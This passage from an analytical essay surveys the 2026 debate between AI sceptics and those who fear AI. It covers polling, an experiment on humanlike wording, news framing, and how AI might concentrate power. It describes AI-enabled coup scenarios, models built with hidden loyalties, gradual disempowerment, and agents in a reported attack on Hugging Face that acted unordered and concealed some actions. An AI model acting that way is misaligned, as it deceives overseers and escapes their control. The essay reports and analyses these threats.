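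Admitting evaluators would be a bigger concession, because the company could no longer choose which failures become public. Anthropic promised to admit them unilaterally, and Altman said that OpenAI would match it. OpenAI had already written of "pacing capabilities when needed" in its account of the July attack. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #190*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October without a good explanation. It may have had a proper reason, but dismissals like these make it harder to believe that a company welcomes people who look for faults.

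### Whether the sceptics changed their minds

Within days of OpenAI's admission, Casey Newton had complained about people who dismissed the attack in *A big week for AI denialism*, published in his newsletter Platformer. Some observers did become more worried as the evidence came in. The journalist Mathew Ingram couldn't say yes or no when he first asked whether people should worry about the Hugging Face attack, but after the August reports he answered "unequivocally yes".

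In May, Marcus saw no need to panic. On 10 October, after reports of further incidents at Anthropic, he published *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). He now wants the government to take these agents off the market until somebody can fix them, as it would a car with defective brakes, and warns that every minute of delay risks disaster. He quotes David Robinson, who had recently left an AI company, as saying that the industry still works too much like a start-up for systems this dangerous.

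His opinion of the technology has changed less than this suggests. Marcus has always said that LLMs are unreliable, and an unreliable system becomes more dangerous when people connect it to the internet. He still rejects the larger claims. In the same week, *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026), the Russian newspaper MK's summary of a Guardian article, reported his reaction to Amodei's prediction that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of bots could take over the whole internet. Marcus called it absurd to think that all of the internet is vulnerable, and he doubted that anyone but a state could disable Google, Amazon or Cloudflare for long.

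He also said AISI had found that Mythos can attack "only" small, weakly defended systems. The institute had written "at least", which sets a minimum rather than a maximum. The word may have changed as the finding passed through two newspapers and a translation. Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, called the internet prediction strange nonsense and blamed the attack on his company on poor human supervision and a "crazy" amount of computing power.

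Other critics still saw talk of doom as a distraction. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that the press obsesses over world-ending software while America's regulators have stopped working. If he is right about the regulators, that is a reason to worry more about AI agents. *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems*, published in Arc Digital, concedes that existential risk deserves some attention but argues that a fixation on it suits people who oppose ordinary regulation.

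Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, concede that the break-ins and the mathematical proofs embarrass people who regard AI as a stochastic parrot, but they don't conclude that AI's admirers were right. They compare an LLM to the tradition behind Homer's epics, in which singers made new performances from a stock of old characters and situations. An agent, in their view, acts such stories out. It can recombine old material, as critics say LLMs do, and still damage a company's servers.

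In September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says such claims are unscientific because nobody can confirm or refute them. This is a fair criticism of a percentage given without an account of how the disaster would happen. It doesn't apply to Amodei's prediction about the internet, which will be wrong if no swarm of bots could take it over by September 2027.

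## What surveys, experiments and news studies show about public belief

Critics who say that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" are telling most people something new. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what AI is doing when it responds to a question. Only 28% chose the answer that it guesses which words should come next. Another 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, calculated these figures from the published data for his blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026).

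Guessing at random among the four answers would have given a 25% chance of being right, and the public as a whole did hardly better, given the margin of error of 3.2 points. Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. More people (39%) knew that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, but a third thought programmers had written down the rules.

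Some of the false answers resemble charges that commentators make. The database answer is close to the claim that AI only copies, and the hidden-person answer recalls the shopping app Nate. But the scoring is a little harsh, because many chatbots now search the web before they answer, and people who say that a chatbot looks things up may have watched it do so.

Mishra worries that people who think AI draws on a database of checked facts will trust its answers too much. That is plausible, but Americans as a whole don't trust AI much. In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 76% said they could trust information from AI hardly ever or only some of the time. Mishra also concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, because only 51% could say what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". But someone can know that chatbots get things wrong without knowing the term.

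In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults to say in their own words which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. According to Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. Science fiction is no longer what most people think of first, though it may still influence how they imagine the future. Anthis and colleagues had suggested that it was one of the most common frames for AI.

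Fewer people credit chatbots with a mind than one might expect from the ELIZA effect. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 37% of Americans thought the AI assistant they mainly used probably or definitely had intentions, while 47% thought it didn't. The September 2025 poll covered only 353 people and has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points.

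### How worried Americans are

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Nearly all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%, and it has barely moved since. ChatGPT and the extinction statement both appeared around that time, so we can't tell from the timing which of them worried people, or whether something else did.

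Concern kept rising only among adults under 30, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. The interviews ended on 28 June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the break-in at Hugging Face, so none of these figures reflects the summer's incidents. The question also groups people who are tired of AI spam with people who expect extinction.

More specific questions also get gloomy answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's report on its February survey, found that 40% of respondents expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive effect. They were less gloomy about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. Most (63%) said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said too slowly.

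Gallup and Bentley University poll Americans on whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% said more harm, up from 31% in 2025, while 9% said more good and just over half said equal amounts of both. The rise returned the share saying more harm to about its 2023 level of 40%, after two years of improving opinion.

In three polls, most Americans said they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The share was 79% in Gallup's poll, which asked about the next ten years, 71% in Pew's, which asked about the next twenty, and 63% in a February poll for *The Economist* by YouGov (2026). Differences in wording, including how easily each poll let people say they weren't sure, probably explain much of the gap.

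Republicans and Democrats differ less over AI than the quarrel about the left's view of it would suggest. Pew found that from 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, but that the two groups were level by June 2025. The blog prorevnews reposted this finding as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The table shows it alongside Pew's other party splits. The figures on jobs come from Pew Research Center's *Why Don’t Some People Use Chatbots?* (2026), and those on confidence come from Gottfried and colleagues. Republicans and Democrats include independents who lean towards each party.

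| View | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 2026 | 68% | 75% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

The president was a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican in 2026, so the question about government partly measures trust in whoever is in office. The answers about companies may have shifted for a similar reason, since several technology executives had moved closer to Donald Trump in the meantime. YouGov also found that Republicans trusted AI more than Democrats or independents did, though only a minority of each group had a fair amount of trust in it. Democratic voters don't seem to be dismissing AI,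 even if left-wing magazines do.

### Whether people who think AI is overrated worry less

If dismissing AI made people complacent, those who rate its abilities lowest should worry about it least. The best way to test this would be to ask the same people how capable they think AI is and how much it worries them, then compare each person's two answers. The polls above report only totals for each question, so they allow only rough inferences.

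One inference is simple arithmetic. In the YouGov poll, 54% said companies were investing too much in AI and 63% said AI would reduce the number of jobs. If *A* and *B* are the shares holding two views, the share holding both is at least *A* + *B* − 1. So at least 17% of Americans think both that companies are overspending on AI and that it will destroy jobs, and the true share could be as high as 54%. (Thinking that companies overspend isn't quite the same as thinking AI is overrated.)

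Gallup found a similar pattern. It asked Americans whether AI does better or worse than people at tasks such as driving a car, giving medical advice and recommending whom to hire. On every task included in both 2023 and 2026, they still thought AI did worse, yet nearly eight in ten expected it to cut jobs. Someone who holds both opinions may expect employers to accept poor work if it is cheap, which is what Doctorow, Bender and Hanna predict.

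The pollster Civiqs surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025. Its *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two thirds didn't trust AI to be safe and half didn't trust it to be helpful, so at least a sixth trusted it to be neither. When people explained in their own words why AI was unsafe, their main reasons were misuse by bad actors, a lack of control and regulation, and inaccurate information. People who gave the last reason saw a weakness of AI as a danger.

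It is unclear how using AI relates to people's opinion of it. Civiqs found that the small group who use AI most often think very highly of it. But young adults use chatbots more than older people do and are also more pessimistic. In Pew's February survey, 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. Both findings can be true if the pessimism comes mostly from young people who seldom use AI, or if young people worry about jobs for reasons largely unrelated to how well chatbots work for them.

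The trend over time doesn't support a simple link either, because the American public's opinion of AI's abilities rose a little while its fear of harm barely changed. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who said AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. The share who said AI does more harm than good went from 40% to 39%. Experiments can test cause and effect more directly. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of what AI could do, but they didn't try to lower those ratings to see whether worry fell.

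There is some evidence that enthusiasts can be worried too. Trippenbach and colleagues used survey data from five countries to identify two groups as especially receptive to warnings about everyday harms, and they named one of them "Tech-Positive Urbanites". Their paper is a guide for campaigners, who want to find such people, so its findings need independent support.

According to these figures, millions of Americans both think AI is feeble and fear it, so the public does not divide neatly into one group that dismisses AI and another that fears it. The figures don't show whether the most dismissive people worry somewhat less than others, or worry about different things, such as a wrong medical answer instead of a loss of human control.

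### Surveys outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, as reported by IT-Online, covers 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. About half of adults were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Excitement was not the most common answer in any country. Many people had heard little about AI, and in the median country 14% had heard nothing at all while 34% had heard a lot.

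In a poll that GZERO Media (2026) described in June, respondents instead said whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Yet Brazil was among the most worried countries in the other survey. People can dislike the spread of AI in daily life and still expect it to benefit their country, so a ranking of countries depends a good deal on the question.

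In the same poll, many people said AI "taking control" was a major source of anxiety, but existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group in the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues. That test measured what might move people to act, and many people can share a fear without acting on it, for example by writing to a politician.

### Humanlike language and plain warnings

Many critics of AI hype object to words that make software sound like a person. Bender, for example, dislikes "hallucination" because it suggests that a chatbot perceives things. The objection assumes that such words change what readers believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested that assumption on 815 people in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

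Researchers recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Four groups read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation taken from published articles. Two groups read about LLMs and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each technology, the researchers edited the same articles into a version with humanlike language and a plain version. In the humanlike version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plain one nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

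A fifth group read unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and serious social harms. One of the articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Everyone took a short reading test after each article, and the researchers left out people who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. That left 718 people in the four main groups and 97 in the fifth.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects:

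- who is responsible when AI causes harm;
- whether people could lose control of AI;
- whether it will match or replace human workers such as doctors and teachers;
- how well testing can make it safe;
- whether it is good or bad for society.

This gave 13 measures, some of them overlapping. For each one, the researchers calculated

effect of humanlike wording = (after − before) for humanlike readers − (after − before) for plain readers

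An ordinary significance test can't support the claim that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor is the ratio between how probable the results would be if the wording had no effect and how probable they would be if it had one. A ratio near 1 means the results barely favor either possibility.

When the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. For LLMs alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers, but with 13 comparisons this could easily be chance.

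The warnings made readers think worse of AI's impact on society, and the results were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. The warnings also lowered confidence in safety testing, for which the same ratio was about 37. But readers changed little or not at all in how much they blamed users and developers, or in how far they expected AI to replace workers. The result was inconclusive on whether people could lose control of AI, although one might expect such articles to affect that belief most. Alarming articles may put people off AI in general without persuading them of that particular danger.

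The result on warnings is less certain than the result on wording. Hou and colleagues compared the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers. For responsibility, loss of control and safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the drop in confidence in testing could therefore come from the questions. This matters less when comparing humanlike and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions. The drop in AI's perceived value to society is also more certain, because people answered the same single question before and after reading.

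Other limits apply to the whole study. Prolific's users aren't typical of the population in age or education. The researchers kept only attentive readers, whereas most people skim. They measured opinions right after participants finished reading, in a session averaging 38 minutes, so they can't say whether the shift lasted. They also acknowledge that reading phrases like "the AI decided" every day for years might change people in ways that one session can't reveal.

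Still, the result counts against blaming public misunderstanding mainly on choice of verbs. Both versions of the neutral articles made the same factual claims, and readers reacted to them in much the same way. The parrots authors objected to the pause letter's talk of powerful digital minds, which is a claim about what AI is as well as a way of speaking. On this evidence, critics would do better to dispute the claim than the wording.

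### Cautionary stories and competing frames in the news

American newspapers tell more cautionary stories about AI than those in some other regions, but they tell gloomier stories about most things. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) collected 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, used for comparison, came up in the same search but were mainly about something else.

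Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote the moral of each story, reduced it to a few keywords and rated the story as positive, neutral or negative. Human readers checked a sample and judged GPT-4o's keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of the stories and Gemini's for 82%. In North American stories about AI, words such as "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation" were unusually common, and "prosperity" and "cooperation" were unusually rare.

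In North America, an article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But the North American comparison articles had a 41% chance, so the region's journalists were less negative about AI than about their other subjects. North American stories about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, but this gap fell to 5.0 points when the researchers accounted for sentiment.

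That adjustment may go too far. Warnings about AI usually sound negative, so removing the effect of sentiment also removes some of the caution that the researchers wanted to measure. Piper and Pearman say that their analysis can't establish what causes what. Another weakness of the regional comparison is that China's English-language press is mostly state-run and has its own reasons to be positive about technology. Neither problem affects the comparison within North America, which is the more striking result.

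*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of news from six countries, found political differences in how American outlets cover AI's risks. It used GPT-4o to sort the harms in each article into seven types, then compared 69 American outlets by political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% of articles from right-wing outlets and 25% of those from left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, whereas left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that discriminated against people of colour.

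On safety, left-wing outlets tended to report that AI systems lacked abilities or were easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about dangerous powers and extinction. This fits Kagan-Kans's complaint about the left better than his hand-picked passages did. But Allaham and colleagues support this contrast with examples and didn't count how often each side wrote this way. Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-wing outlets. The researchers also had to leave out paywalled articles, including some of the most influential journalism.

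People's reliance on AI and the loss of human agency got the least coverage of any type of harm, at about 9% of articles across the six countries. This category includes worries that chatbots will replace human company. If campaigners are right that people worry most about family and relationships, journalists gave the least coverage to their readers' main concern.

The interviews by Anthis and colleagues help explain how a story changes as people repeat it, which counting topics doesn't reveal. They argue that when people repeat a warning such as "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation", they easily drop the call for regulation, and that the prediction alone may excite investors. They describe "stochastic parrots" and "marketing ploy" as frames that work in a similar way, shortening a long argument to a phrase that people can use against a claim they distrust. One man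 they interviewed in 2023 called talk of AI as a coworker "more a marketing ploy" than a reasonable claim. He also said that when he hears words like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". Anthis and colleagues didn't measure whether frames change what people do, so their account of how the warning gets shortened is plausible but not yet shown.

### Whom journalists quote and what people click on

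Companies have long supplied much of the news about AI. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford examined British coverage in 2018 and found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and roughly one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk. The study predates ChatGPT, and critics have become much more prominent since, but it suggests that sceptics were right to complain that the news relied on the industry's own account of AI.

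Journalists have also found harms that companies would rather have kept quiet. Allaham and colleagues point to reporting on a Dutch scandal over child benefits and on COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Many entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, rely on newspaper articles.

Negative headlines tend to attract more clicks online. In a 2023 paper, Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed tests in which the website Upworthy had shown different readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%. The stories weren't about AI, but there is little reason to expect AI to be an exception. The effect could help a headline about AI causing extinction as much as one about AI being a swindle, since both are negative.

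Anthis and colleagues compared about 370,000 newspaper articles with 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. The newspapers gave relatively more space to products and components, such as smart home devices, while the Twitter posts gave more to social issues, such as European law. Many verified users were journalists and public figures, so their posts are better evidence of what commentators discussed than of what the public wanted to read.

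Most people seem to read little about AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) uses browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. About six in ten visited a search page with an AI-generated summary at the top, but visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. For many people, then, AI is something that appears above the search results when they look up a fact, which may be why so many think it works like a database.

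## What each view does to the debate about concentrated power

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, both say that a few technology companies have too much power. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes Hawley calling their concentration of capital, information and political power "without precedent in the American experience". Many people who dismiss AI and many who fear it would agree with him. But they disagree about how AI could concentrate power, that is, give a small group lasting control over wealth, government or force.

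Some say that companies gain power from AI's enormous costs and from people's belief in it, whether or not it works well. Others say that capable AI could replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers need. Still others think the main danger is that safety rules could shield the leading companies from competition. The warning about rulers depends on AI becoming very capable, but the other two could come true even if AI disappoints its buyers.

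### Companies that gain whether or not AI works

In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute warns against accepting the technology companies' plans for AI, and says the warning holds "whether or not the technology even works well". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Large AI models need vast amounts of computing, and a few companies own most of the computers.
2. Those companies earn money whenever somebody trains or uses a model, whether or not the user benefits.
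3. Belief in AI also brings the companies investment, tax breaks and government contracts, and gives employers an excuse to cut jobs or make them worse.
4. So a few companies gain wealth and political influence even if AI disappoints.

The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of the report, explains how the companies can profit even if AI disappoints. Cloud companies rent out computers, so they earn money while everyone else is still finding out whether AI works as promised. If a hospital spends a year learning that a chatbot can't summarise its records properly, it has still paid for the computing. For this reason, the institute thinks Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to gain. More efficient models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, don't necessarily weaken their position, because improving on the best models still takes enormous computing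 power.

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna make a similar argument about work. The introduction to their short version of the book, *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, says that the goals behind AI are cutting labour costs, automating services and concentrating power, and that none of these is new. *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, which introduces an interview with the two in the magazine *In These Times*, adds that hype scares workers into compliance. A worker who believes a machine could replace her may not ask for a pay rise, even if no such machine exists.

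Some conservatives share the complaint about public money. The Blaze's *Time to pump the brakes on Big Tech’s AI boondoggle* (2025) objects that states are gutting zoning laws and erasing taxes for the richest companies in history, and argues that a real innovation wouldn't need handouts. (That doesn't follow, since railways were a real innovation and the American government still gave their builders huge areas of land.)

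Power based on belief may disappear when the belief does, which is a weakness of this account. A customer who gains nothing from AI will probably stop paying for it. The AI Now Institute partly agrees, calling the companies' power "vastly inflated". But by the time customers stop believing in AI, a company may already have its tax exemptions and power lines, and an employer may have dismissed staff.

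The institute's description of the business is also outdated. It wrote in 2025 that AI had no profit-making uses and that none were likely to appear soon. One of its examples was Anthropic, which investors valued at $61.5 billion although it had burned through $5.6 billion. Anthropic may still be losing money, but it no longer lacks customers, judging by its reported sales in 2026.

This hardly weakens the AI Now Institute's conclusion, because a company with eager customers has more power than one without. The institute could drop its claim that AI often doesn't work and keep nearly everything else. However, its account can't explain how AI would give anyone a kind of power that money doesn't already buy. A company that sells a useless product can hire lobbyists and pay for election advertising, but it can't use the product to run a police force.

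### Rulers who no longer need people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. Commanders refused, and the coup collapsed after three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a coup in which nobody is in a position to refuse. They set out the danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025):

1. Anyone who seizes power illegally needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers.
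2. These people can refuse, resign or warn others, which stops some coups and deters others.
3. AI may become able to do their work, and may do it without refusing.
4. A small group that controls such AI could therefore take power, and keep it, without much support.

They describe three ways AI could concentrate power. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone who helps build a model could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after an army or ministry adopted it. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

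*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outcome without any plotters. It starts from the fact that companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to pay for labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this need for people does at least as much as elections to keep institutions roughly serving people's interests, though we seldom notice it because it has always been there.

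AI could gradually remove companies' and governments' need for people, through decisions that each seem sensible. A company that replaces its accountants with cheaper software beats a competitor that doesn't. An army that lets AI make fast decisions may beat one that waits for officers. As people earn less, they buy less and pay less tax, so companies and governments have less reason to please them. Companies can also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which can neglect their citizens because they live on income from oil or similar sources.

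They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever and still vote, but they have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can't afford necessities. In both cases, unlike in a coup, power may pass to the AI systems themselves rather than to any group of people.

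The comparison with oil states is less alarming than it looks. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people in most rich countries do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes matter only if officials count them honestly and soldiers respect the result, and that AI might replace the officials and soldiers too. That is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend less on who pays taxes than on who controls the army and the police.

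*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. People who have lost their incomes could interrupt that progress by striking, electing a government that taxes or bans the machines, or refusing to buy what the companies sell. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run policing to prevent unrest before it becomes serious. The outcome depends partly on how quickly the backlash and the technology develop, and they give no dates.

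Today's agents are also poorly suited to a coup. The ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did things that nobody had ordered and hid some of them, so a dictator who replaced his generals with similar agents might not remain in charge. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that somebody who tried to take over a country with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use people to keep it in check, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. This risk might discourage a careful plotter, but it should not reassure anyone else.

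### Rules that only large companies can afford

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two kinds of supporter. Baptists backed them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers backed them because the laws closed the legal shops. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups as the bootleggers. David Sacks, Donald Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025.

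The economic part of the argument is simple. If complying with a rule costs every company about the same amount *F* a year, the burden on a company with revenue *R* is

*F* / *R*

Suppose an annual safety audit costs $10 million. OpenAI, whose sales are reportedly running at nearly $70 billion a year, would spend about 0.014% of its sales on the audit. A start-up with annual sales of $50 million would spend 20%, and might give up or sell itself to a bigger company.

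Lawmakers can avoid much of this by exempting small companies. California's law on frontier models, which the governor signed in September 2025, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties are mainly to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, not to undergo audits, but even the imaginary $10 million audit would cost a company of that size less than 2% of its revenue. Compulsory licences for training models would be harder to defend, because a newcomer couldn't begin until a regulator approved, and the established companies would probably help write the test.

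The claim about motives is less secure, because the companies don't all want the same thing. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act, which suggests it didn't expect those rules to protect it. Anthropic has favoured more regulation than its rivals. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, suggest that more regulation suits a company that sells itself as the ethical choice. That may be true, but attracting customers who prefer careful companies is a different advantage from having a law that keeps competitors out.

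Andreessen's argument also covers only one way a few companies could stay dominant. The same few companies can dominate a market with no AI rules, because the cost of chips and data centres keeps out far more competitors than an audit would.

### Five proposals, if AI is weak and if it is strong

Someone who doesn't know how capable AI will become can still ask which policies would be worth having whether it turns out weak or strong. In the table, "weak" means that AI helps with text and code but can't replace whole groups of staff, and "strong" means that it can do most of the work of officials, soldiers and engineers.

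| Proposal | If AI is weak | If AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data centres | Keeps its point: neighbours still bear the costs | May also slow the companies down, unless they build elsewhere |
| Payment for training data | Keeps its point: companies still used people's work | More money to share out, but no limit on how companies use AI |
| Antitrust action | Keeps its point: a few companies still dominate cloud computing | Spreads control of strong models, but may speed up the race to build them |
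| Outside audits of frontier developers | Keeps part of its point: auditors can check security and sales claims | Can also look for dangerous abilities and hidden loyalties |
| Rules on who may use the strongest models | Loses most of its point | Could stop a small group from using AI to seize power |

Paying authors for training data makes sense in both cases, but it is an imperfect policy. If AI earns little, there will be little money to pay them with. And if every developer must buy licences for its data, the policy may entrench the leading firms, because companies that can afford $1.5 billion, as Anthropic could in its settlement over pirated books, will have an advantage over those that can't.

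Antitrust action also raises a problem that anyone who thinks AI is weak can ignore. Breaking up a company that holds the only dangerous model would leave several companies with one each. That would make a secret takeover harder, because the others could notice and resist, but it would also create competitors who may cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

The last proposal is the least familiar. A company could require two senior people to approve any unusual use of its strongest model, keep records that the chief executive can't delete, and train the model to refuse when he asks for help with something illegal. A government could forbid military AI to take orders from a single official outside the normal chain of command, and buy its systems from more than one developer. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards of this type. For a chatbot that writes mediocre emails, they would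 be an absurd amount of paperwork. (Even then there would be some reason to restrict police use of face recognition, which can do harm when it works badly.)

A sceptic doesn't have to be convinced that strong AI is coming to support such safeguards. Let *q* be the probability that AI becomes strong enough for them to matter, *B* the expected benefit if it does, and *C* their cost. They are worth having if

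*qB* > *C*, or *q* > *C* / *B*

If a measure's benefit would be a thousand times its cost, a 0.1% chance of that benefit is enough to justify it. This reasoning needs care, because a large enough benefit would justify almost anything, including much more surveillance of citizens. It is most convincing for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as keeping records of who used a model and for what.

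A person who regards AI as a con still has good reasons to support three of the five proposals and part of a fourth, but no reason to care who instructs the strongest models.

### Data centres and the fear of winning the wrong fight

Opponents of AI in the United States have had their clearest victories in disputes over data centres. Brookings cites figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, showing that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, roughly as many projects as in all of 2025. The count does not separate blocked projects from those that were only delayed.

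People can support these campaigns without deciding whether AI is capable. If a nearby data center raises a family's electricity bill, they have the same complaint either way. This helps explain why the campaigns attract people from both parties and include both those who dismiss AI and those who fear it.

Schneier and Sanders support the campaigns but worry that they hide "the bigger prize". They note that the market for business software is about twice the size of American companies' spending on data centres in 2026. They think AI companies want the income of whole industries, such as law, design, medicine and teaching, and would rather argue about where to put data centres than about whether their products should replace teachers.

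Schneier and Sanders also doubt that the victories against data centres are as large as they look. Campaigns seem to succeed mostly against early, speculative plans that might never have been built. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. If more AI eventually runs on phones and laptops, demand for giant data centres could fall while AI companies' influence over work and politics keeps growing.

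Their suspicion that the companies may be counting on opponents to exhaust themselves over data centres is harder to accept, because they offer no evidence of such a plan. A company that wanted a harmless distraction would also have little need to sue a small town to get its data centre built.

They also haven't shown that the campaigns against data centres crowd out other efforts. Flaccavento (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Just the Tip of the Iceberg*, presents the buildings as part of a broader model of extraction, particularly from rural areas, so at least one opponent has gone from the local fight to the larger one. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres until the country has national safeguards, which uses the buildings as leverage to get rules for the technology. We don't yet know whether these campaigns use up people's energy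 or draw them into wider efforts on AI. A researcher could test this by surveying towns before and after a data centre dispute, and comparing residents' support for other AI laws with support in similar towns where nobody proposed a data centre.

### What election money bought in New York

The owners of technology companies also try to influence AI policy directly. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a campaign group that may spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Brookings says the group started with $140 million, reportedly including $50 million from Andreessen's investment firm and $50 million from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Employees of AI companies set up a rival group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collects small donations and has far less to spend.

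Leading the Future has so far spent more against Alex Bores, a computer scientist in New York's state assembly, than against any other target. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a law that makes frontier developers disclose more about safety. In 2026 he ran for the Democratic nomination in a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* describes his programme, which included independent safety tests of frontier models and a possible kill switch. He also proposed taxing AI use and taking shares in the leading companies, and paying out the proceeds to compensate for lost jobs.

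On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most votes counted. Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million against him, but super PACs that favour AI safety had spent well over twice as much to support him, so the difference in spending doesn't explain his loss.

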